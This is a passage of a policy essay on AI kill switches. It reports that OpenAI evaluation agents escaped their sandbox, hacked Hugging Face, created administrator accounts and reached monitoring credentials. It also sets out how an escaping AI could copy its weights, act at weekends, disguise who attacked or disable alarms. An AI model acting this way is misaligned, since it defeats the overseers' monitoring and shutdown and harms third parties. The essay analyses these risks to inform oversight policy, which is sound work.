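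Most dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published with it. The 27 June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the start and peak of the attack come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

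| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on duty let the tests continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | The main attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
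| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore noticed the attack 11 days after it began, and needed another day to work out that Hugging Face was a victim. Measured from 26 May, when an agent first reached the internet without permission, the head start *d* was nearly eight weeks. These agents were looking for test answers, but an AI that was trying to escape and could read its own weights could have sent out nearly 1,200 copies in 11 days, one after another. This assumes the speed worked out earlier, a little over 13 minutes per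 copy for a trillion-parameter model.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the messages another team had seen in late May, so they repaired the damage and restarted the tests without realising that the agents were working together.

The decision of 27 June looks bad in hindsight, but a single alert can mean very little. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor flags the dangerous one along with 1 percent of the others. Staff will get about 101 alerts, about 100 of them false. If they stop work for every alert, their managers will probably tell them to be less cautious.

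The July incident may make OpenAI look worse at noticing problems than it usually is. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. According to an OpenAI employee interviewed in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. On the other hand, these agents were not very careful. On 4 July they overloaded one of OpenAI's services until it stopped working. An AI that was trying to stay hidden would presumably have been harder to notice.

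It might also have interfered with the alarm. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from the security monitoring tool whose alert finally started the investigation.

OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work separately, but they divided up the work, offered each other help and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". Some stopped working on their own test and gathered whatever might be useful to the group. They also got in each other's way, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. This was a clumsy, unplanned version of a centralised AI actor. Someone watching each agent separately could easily have missed it, because many individual steps would have looked like ordinary attempts to cheat on a test.

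OpenAI needed more than a week to shut everything down after it understood what was happening. On 20 July its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and blocked the test from running. By 23 July they had stopped every job they knew of that used the research model or its close relatives, and had locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version that it had overlooked. OpenAI owned these models and had never released them, so a government looking for copies on other people's machines would have a harder job.

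### Who is behind an attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face's security team had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI got in touch. But Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it, and it went to the police before learning that the attacker was a customer's AI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it later changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a member of staff within minutes, any day of the week. The attack had peaked over a weekend, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July also came at weekends. An AI that wanted a longer head start could choose to act at a weekend.

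The two companies identified the attacker by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same ones. They did this only four days after Hugging Face's announcement, partly because both companies wanted the answer and were willing to share what they knew, which might not be true of two rival governments.

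RAND has studied how officials might react to a cyberattack before they know who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. In the scenario, rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack, and the committee had to work out what was happening and recommend a response. Participants wanted different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

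The right response to an attack depends on who is behind it. Threatening China would do nothing to stop an AI acting for itself, and asking China to help delete the AI would be foolish if China had launched it. An AI could therefore gain time by making its attack look like somebody else's. It would only need to create enough doubt to keep the committee arguing.

Many participants thought that current capabilities would be inadequate against such an attack, and that an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue AI was responsible. This pessimism was largely due to the scenario, in which the agents had already spread very widely. An earlier warning would have given the committee better options. Participants wanted the government to prepare a response plan before any crisis, strengthen critical infrastructure, and get better at analysing AI systems and cyberattacks quickly.

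### An alert within twelve minutes

In August OpenAI announced improvements to its sandboxes and monitoring. On Sunday 20 September an agent that was not supposed to have internet access began sending questions to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. An alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The agent's training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff stopped it roughly two and a half hours after the alert. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) takes these times from OpenAI's incident report.

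OpenAI noticed the problem much faster than it had in July. The alert came 12 minutes after the first query, but the run continued for roughly another 150 minutes, more than ten times as long as it would take to send out a trillion-parameter model. The delay may have happened because whoever acknowledged the alert assumed the automatic stop had worked. If so, having a kill switch slowed the people responsible, and testing the switch regularly would matter as much as having one.

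OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for the second time in less than three months, and said it would not restart until it had fixed the gap and had people attack the system to look for others (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). The first pause had lasted two weeks. OpenAI also gave up training the model involved. It expected to have to pause again as AI develops (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). So a leading developer will sometimes stop its own work when an incident becomes public, even with rivals close behind.

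The figure of 12 minutes applies only to an incident that OpenAI caught, and there is no such figure for incidents that nobody has noticed. After July the company acknowledged dozens of other cases in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia. An outside research firm, Transluce, found signs that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not reply to Kahn about this.

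Other developers have had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed in April that an internal version of its Mythos model had gained access it was not supposed to have. Booth writes that the company found out when one of its researchers got an email from the model while having lunch in a park.

A government has even less chance of noticing a problem inside a company, because it mostly relies on the company to report one. California and New York require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only if the incidents could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Booth points out that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what happened in July. The New York bill originally included a broader reporting requirement, which its sponsor, Alex Bores, said was removed because of lobbying by OpenAI and others.

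### The order to Anthropic

The American government can act very fast. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, officials reportedly phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Daily Sabah, *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, 2026, citing Axios). Anthropic did not withdraw them, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it cut off everyone worldwide.

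The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials can send one without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. This letter also threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules the department cited covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. A larger problem is that a customer who sends a question to a model and gets an answer may not have received an export at all. The customer never sees the weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service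 outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign company might ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But the rules also leave out compiled software in this situation, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and make it help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had seen the technique reveal a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.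 The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and rents computers to it. If so, a company that controlled one of Anthropic's most important supplies noticed a problem and took it to the government, although in principle it could have threatened to withhold the computers itself.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the department had at least a plausible legal framework, but objected in Lawfare to how it had used its power. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the defence secretary now celebrated that decision again. The government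 reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set proper standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly said that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

Others criticised the choice of tool. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes export control as the fastest and least accountable tool the government had, and notes that the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing new models only ten days earlier. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that officials lack proportionate remedies for cases that call for something between inaction and a shutdown. Without such remedies,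 officials would probably hesitate too long in some cases and overreact in others.

The order lasted 18 days. In the last week, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to let the government test its leading models before release and, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, to look for and deal with security risks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so an open fight with the government could have been very expensive for it. The government wanted a settlement too. Rozenshtein thought a long ban might damage confidence in the whole American AI industry.

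This is the best evidence so far that a government can make a leading AI company switch off a service within a day, even when the company disagrees and the law is unclear. It is weaker evidence about an AI acting for itself. The order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to stop running them. American employees could presumably have kept using them inside the company, so a model with its own aims would still have had computers to run on, even though it had lost its customers. Anthropic also obeyed at once. A company controlled by an AI, or by executives planning a coup, might have gone to court, pretended to comply or ignored the order.

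Officials acted within hours, but also arbitrarily, because they didn't have to publish their evidence, meet a standard or convince a judge first. Rozenshtein's process would make it harder for a president to punish a company he disliked, but every extra step before the order takes effect would add to an AI's head start. One way to keep some of the speed and some of the protection against abuse is to let an order take effect immediately and review it soon afterwards.

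### Requests and refusals

A government can also ask a company to pause its work rather than order it to. On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit later work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) also cites a Financial Times report that the two companies' unpublished discoveries had prompted the agency's public warning about encryption that week.

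On 5 December the companies responded with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Three days later the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI down, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

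In June anyone could see that two models had disappeared, and Bloomberg published the letter within four days. In December, by contrast, outsiders could not establish whether the agency had asked for a pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Quiet cooperation can be useful, since attackers might have learned from a public order where to look. But a request works only if the company wants to cooperate, and if the request is secret, nobody else can tell whether the company complied.

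Sometimes a government notices a problem and decides to do nothing. In September, after months of news about OpenAI's agents, President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about the dangers of AI. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot. According to Condon, he thinks fears about AI are overblown. His administration was clearly able to intervene, since it had taken two models off the market in June over a disputed weakness. Whether it intervenes in a given incident seems to depend a great deal on politics, and it might be unlikely to shut down an AI that was helping the country stay ahead of China.

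### Kill switch laws

Two members of the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that would put shutdown orders on a clearer footing. They cited the Hugging Face incident, although the draft is dated 13 July, three days before anybody outside the companies knew about it, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out. The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company that meets three conditions:

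1. It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices.
2. It offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. The secretary of homeland security could order it to do any of these things after what the bill calls a covered incident. There are four kinds:

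- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by getting hold of its own weights without permission.

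The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If it received an order, it could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. This is close to the compromise suggested above, with action first and review afterwards. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order, and report to Congress after giving it.

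Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the Act's ordinary rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. If a company only just met the third condition, the larger fine would use up a year's revenue from the system in 25 days. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so the same fine would be about 15 percent of its revenue. It would do little to deter executives who expected to control the country within a month.

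The bill's second condition has much the same effect as an exemption for open weights, although no clause explicitly exempts them. A developer that only publishes its weights for download provides no hosted service, so the Act would probably not apply to it. A large cloud company that sold access to the same model could still be covered, but its kill switch would work only on its own computers. Anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running the model. The secretary would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers release their weights, so a later rule might apply more widely.

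The Act might not have applied to the July incident either. A covered incident has to happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that breaking into another company was no longer part of the test, though OpenAI's lawyers would probably disagree. The research model that did most of the damage also seems to fail the second and third conditions, because OpenAI had never offered it to customers and earned nothing from it. Developers' newest and most capable models spend their first months inside the company, where the bill would have the least effect.

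The bill's triggers are also written for an AI that has departed from what its developer or operator wanted. If three executives used an obedient model to take over the government, the model would be pursuing the goals they intended. The secretary would have to show that the model had hidden something from a monitor or resisted a shutdown, and it might have done neither until the coup was nearly over.

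Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would instead leave control of the switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill when Kennedy introduced it in September. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. According to Stan's 26 September account, Congress had passed neither of the two bills.

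Kennedy's approach would work against an AI acting for itself if its developer noticed in time and was willing to stop it, as OpenAI was in September. It would not work against the developer's own executives. Lieu and Moran's approach could stop those executives, but the president can fire the secretary of homeland security, and the president could be the person using the AI to seize power. He would then decide whether to shut down every rival system as well as his own.

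## What it costs society to switch an AI off

An official with a kill switch still has to decide whether to use it. Stopping a research model with no customers would do almost no harm outside the company that made it, but stopping a model that schedules operations, answers emergency calls and checks payments would hurt the public within hours. The official might have to give the order before anyone was sure the model was dangerous.

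### Dependence in both directions

By Emerson's definitions, people who come to need an AI give power over themselves to the AI or to whoever controls it. This weakens any threat to withhold the AI's supplies. Suppose a government wants inspectors to examine a company's AI, thinks the inspection is worth $1 billion to the public, and threatens to cut off the company's electricity. If the cutoff would cost the public $10 million a day, the government could keep it up for 100 days before the cost exceeded the benefit. If people relied on the AI more heavily and the cutoff cost $500 million a day, the government could keep it up for only two days, and a company with two days of diesel could run its generators for that long.

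A small group controlling an AI could openly exploit the harm a shutdown would cause, by telling the government which hospitals would lose service. An AI acting for itself would not have to threaten anyone. If it worked well and cheaply, customers would build it into their businesses, and shutting it down would become more disruptive. To outsiders, this would look like ordinary commercial success.

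### How much people relied on AI in late 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The number of people who can use a model is a poor measure of how many would struggle without it, but some companies are now building models into their daily work. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will give Anthropic's model Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and that DXC, another technology company, will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

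Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic is the company best placed to stop Claude, but it would lose much of its own capacity to work if it did.

Spending figures can miss a lot of reliance on AI. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that such models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and that one of them summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid the models'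 developers anything.

The committees fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE. American phone carriers kept buying the two companies' equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' warning as saying that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The committees' foreword is less definite, saying that replacing AI models "can take months of work" and applying "years" to the earlier cases. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, and said it could switch away from most of the others.

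A company that knows which models it runs could probably remove one within months, but a whole economy would more plausibly need years, because developers can adapt an open model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that tracing these adapted models is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. To remove a dangerous model from thousands of products, officials would first have to learn which products contained it.

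### What outages have cost

Accidental outages are the closest thing to a test of a large shutdown. *Microsoft email, teams goes out globally puts cloud concentration risk* (Owens, 2026) describes a failure at Microsoft that cut business users off from email, the meeting service Teams and the AI assistant Copilot from 12 to 14 November 2026. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists police departments, schools and governments among those affected.

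Estimates of the insured losses range from $100 million to $700 million (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). The risk-modelling company CyberCube thought they would probably be less than $100 million and put its upper bound at $350 million (O’Hanlon, 2026, *Global Microsoft outage losses will be less than £75m*). The full cost must be higher. Claims depend on waiting periods and on whether a policy covers accidental failures (Recamara, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*).

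Survey estimates are larger. The software company Splunk estimates that downtime costs about $15,000 a minute, or $900,000 an hour, and that companies in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, lose an average of $300 million a year to unplanned outages (Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*). New Relic, another software company, estimates that a serious outage costs $1.85 million an hour. Both companies sell tools for preventing outages, so they have a reason to prefer high figures. In an Uptime Institute survey, which Haranas also cites, 57 percent of operators said their latest major outage had cost more than $100,000, an amount that an outage would reach in under seven minutes at Splunk's rate.

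The June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models was closer to a deliberate shutdown of an AI, though a fairly mild one. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the effect on business went well beyond the foreign nationals the order named, and that companies might have to check internal tools and autonomous agents with a model embedded in them. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch to those. The two withdrawn models were also new, and few companies had had time to reorganise around them.

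### How sure a controller would have to be

Let *p* be the chance that an AI will cause a disaster if it stays on, *H* the harm from that disaster, and *C* the cost of stopping the AI. Leaving it on has an expected cost of *pH*, while stopping it costs *C* for certain. Stopping is the better choice if *pH* is greater than *C*, so the suspicion needed to act is

*p*\* = *C* ÷ *H*

Splunk's hourly figure gives a rough scale for *C*. If all the companies in the Global 2000 lost all their computing at once, they would lose

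2,000 × $900,000 × 24 = $43.2 billion a day

or about $302 billion in a week. Suppose that stopping an AI for a week would cause some share of that loss, and that the disaster would cost $1 trillion, an invented figure.

| Share of the full loss caused by stopping the AI | Cost of a week's shutdown | Suspicion needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3 billion | 0.3% |
| 10% | $30 billion | 3% |
| 50% | $151 billion | 15% |
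| 100% | $302 billion | 30% |

The monitor in the earlier example flagged one dangerous test along with about 100 harmless ones, so each alert had about a 1 percent chance of being correct. That would justify a shutdown only in the top row of the table. If the operator checked all the flagged tests again with an independent monitor of the same quality, the second monitor would flag the dangerous test and about one harmless one. A test flagged twice would then have about a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, which would justify a shutdown in every row. But the AI would keep running during the second check. Society's reliance on the AI therefore makes a shutdown more harmful and also lengthens the AI's head start *d*, because the operator needs more evidence before acting.

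If copies elsewhere cut a shutdown's chance of preventing the disaster to 50 percent, all the thresholds double. The lowest rises to 60 percent, so two alerts are no longer enough.

Reliance can raise *H* too, since an AI that runs power stations can do more damage than one that writes advertisements. If *C* and *H* both doubled, the threshold would stay the same. It rises when *C* grows and *H* does not. For example, an AI might help someone make a biological weapon whether or not it also does the accounts of half the world's companies. If the disaster were human extinction, *H* would be so large that even a tiny suspicion would justify almost any shutdown. Officials may not reason that way, because the public would feel the disruption at once and might never learn that the shutdown had prevented anything.

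### Needing people without obeying them

Shu and Wei write that "Human dependence does not by itself preserve human control." They are responding to the argument that an AI can't really take control if it needs human workers and infrastructure. They point out that large bureaucracies, logistics systems and financial networks all depend on people, yet produce results that no individual governs. A clerk in a payment network can't change where the world's money goes, even though she can stop doing her own job. On their account, human control depends on whether a human institution still has the highest authority and can interrupt the system.

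Governments do sometimes interrupt systems that society depends on. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States during a panic. The government had the authority and the banks obeyed, but they started reopening a week later because the country could not do without them for long. A government might likewise be able to pause an AI that everyone relied on, but find it much harder to keep it switched off permanently.

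Shu and Wei also explain why the cost of going back rises over time. Once an organisation gives a task to an AI, it redesigns other work around the AI's output, cuts staff, and lets its procedures for unusual cases fall out of use. They write this as

*m*(*t* + 1) = *m*(*t*) + *δs*(*t*)

where *m* is how far the rest of the organisation has adapted to the AI, *s* is the share of tasks the AI does, and *δ* sets the speed. An office that gives an AI half its work for four years will have adapted as much as one that gives it everything for two. A trial that nobody ends can therefore become hard to reverse, even if each manager who extended it thought of it as temporary.

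### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose the ability to switch AI off even if no AI tried to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well both because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because they need human work and thought to function. This dependence on people may matter more than deliberate steering, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

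In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Someone can buy a coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer has a wage to spend. If AI did most of the work, most income would go to the AI's owners or to the AI systems themselves, and companies would produce what those buyers wanted. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford food or land because AI businesses outbid them.

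On culture, they argue that beliefs that ruined their holders tended to disappear when those people's communities failed, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such beliefs in circulation without human believers. A small early case is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

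States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and this need has often pushed governments to provide schools and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Such a state has less need to tax its citizens and so less reason to listen to them. If AI also replaced police and officials, fewer people would be able to refuse the state's orders, even if nobody had planned a coup.

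All this would weaken the public's control, because a government or company that needed people less would have less to fear from strikes and boycotts if it refused to switch an AI off. There might also be no single system to switch off, since each AI could be doing exactly what its owner had asked.

### Objections and replies

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links through which states, markets and culture restrain each other can also carry harmful influence. Governments regulate companies and voters can replace governments, but tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would make up for lost wages, but its citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

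The rentier comparison is weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it. Pensioners also do well in many rich countries although nobody needs their labour, but they have allies among the workers, who expect to retire one day. Those allies would lose influence too if AI did most of the work.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse. The people in them seem to slide towards disaster without serious opposition, which is unlike most of history. He argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise against it long before it does. He thinks the expectation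 of very powerful AI could itself cause a sharp break in society, which he calls a social singularity.

This has some support from events in 2026, when politicians proposed several kill switch laws within months of the Hugging Face incident. But Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence law and opinion, and that better surveillance would make protest less effective. Resistance would therefore work best early, while employers and governments still needed the people resisting.

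*Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), models how wide use of AI could lead to lost jobs and then to people being unable to afford to live. It concludes that much of managing this risk would consist of controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. These measures would prevent the worst poverty, but an income from the state would not give people back the bargaining power they had as workers.

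### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately give up some decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and quoted public remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers.

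Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it.

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks more autonomy is often desirable when an AI drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software. He added that it may make sense to slow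 or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs, or to limit how far AI can develop more powerful systems by itself (Ya Libnan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI*, a reprint of Axios's coverage).

The distinction between governing and doing a task is reasonable, and none of the executives quoted appears to want AI to govern. But a shutdown does more harm the more tasks people rely on AI to do. A country could keep every elected official and judge, hand driving, drug design and software development to AI, and find after ten years that it could not stop the AI for even a week without unacceptable harm. Meta and OpenAI sell AI for such tasks too, so their leaders' statements about human agency do not settle how much people should rely on it.

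### Keeping a shutdown affordable

Customers can lower *C* by keeping another way to do the work during a shutdown, such as a different model, an older program or trained staff. In the row of the table where stopping the AI causes 10 percent of the full loss, a fallback that took over completely after one day would cut the cost from $30 billion to $4.3 billion. The suspicion needed to act would fall from 3 percent to about 0.4 percent, so a single alert would be enough.

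The fallback has to be independent of the system it replaces. Two models from one developer may share a flaw or a hidden loyalty, and an official who distrusted one would probably distrust both. Models from different companies can also depend on the same supplier. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected by Microsoft's November outage.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend that Britain record the risk of losing access to leading AI models in national risk registers and in its technology procurement terms. They also want Britain to run such models locally, to protect against a "foreign kill switch", and to negotiate guarantees of access with other governments. These measures would protect hospitals and companies from an American order like the one in June. They could also make a dangerous AI harder to stop, because it would run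 in more places and more governments would have to agree to shut it down. A guarantee of access would therefore need an exception for emergencies.

In Britain, Lord Tim Clement-Jones proposed giving the government emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* argues that British companies must also rely less on foreign technology. In the United States, most proposed laws on AI shutdown deal with the developer's ability to stop a model. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that using such a switch could disrupt daily work around the world, and that organisations need a plan for it.

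An untested plan may fail, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September. The surest test is to turn the AI off for a few hours and see what breaks, but a company may not find this worth the money. Suppose a company would lose $900,000 an hour in a full outage and a tenth of that, $90,000, without its AI. A week without the AI would cost it about $15 million, or about $2 million with a fallback that worked after a day. If the fallback works only because of a yearly eight-hour drill that costs $720,000, the drill is worth the money only if the company expects such a shutdown more often than about once in 18 years.

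The public would also gain from the drill, because officials could then order a shutdown on weaker evidence, but the company earns nothing from that benefit. This is a good reason for governments to require drills, at least in hospitals, banks and utilities. Some of those organisations would also have to employ enough trained people to run the service by hand, even in years without a shutdown.

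## Courts, rival states, rival companies and dispersed knowledge

If an official leaves an AI running because they think switching it off would do too much harm, others might still restrain it. A court can rule against the company that owns the AI, a rival company can win its customers, and a rival state can threaten its data centres. There are three well-known arguments that many separate institutions restrain a central power. James Madison, who helped write the American constitution, based his on opposing interests. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his on the limits of what a central authority can know, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom based hers on authorities with overlapping responsibilities.

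### Opposed interests

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison explained how the branches of government under the proposed US Constitution could keep each other in their places. He thought each branch needed the legal means to resist the others, and its members needed a personal reason to use them, because he did not expect written limits or good character to be enough. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who defends the Senate's powers because they are also his own protects the public whether or not he cares about it.

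The branches also have to be independent. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have little say in appointing members of the others, and not to depend on them for pay. He accepted that other branches could appoint judges, because he thought a permanent post would soon destroy the judges' sense of dependence. He wrote that dividing power between the states and the federal government added "a double security". He also thought a large country had so many competing interests that a majority could seldom combine for an unjust purpose.

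A judge with a permanent post and a public salary is independent of an AI company by Madison's test. She would be less independent if her court could not get through its cases without the company's model to summarise evidence and draft rulings. If ministries, courts and newspapers all gave such work to copies of one model, they would still be separate in law, but their staff would be acting on advice from a single source. Copies of one model may have no rival ambitions to set against each other.

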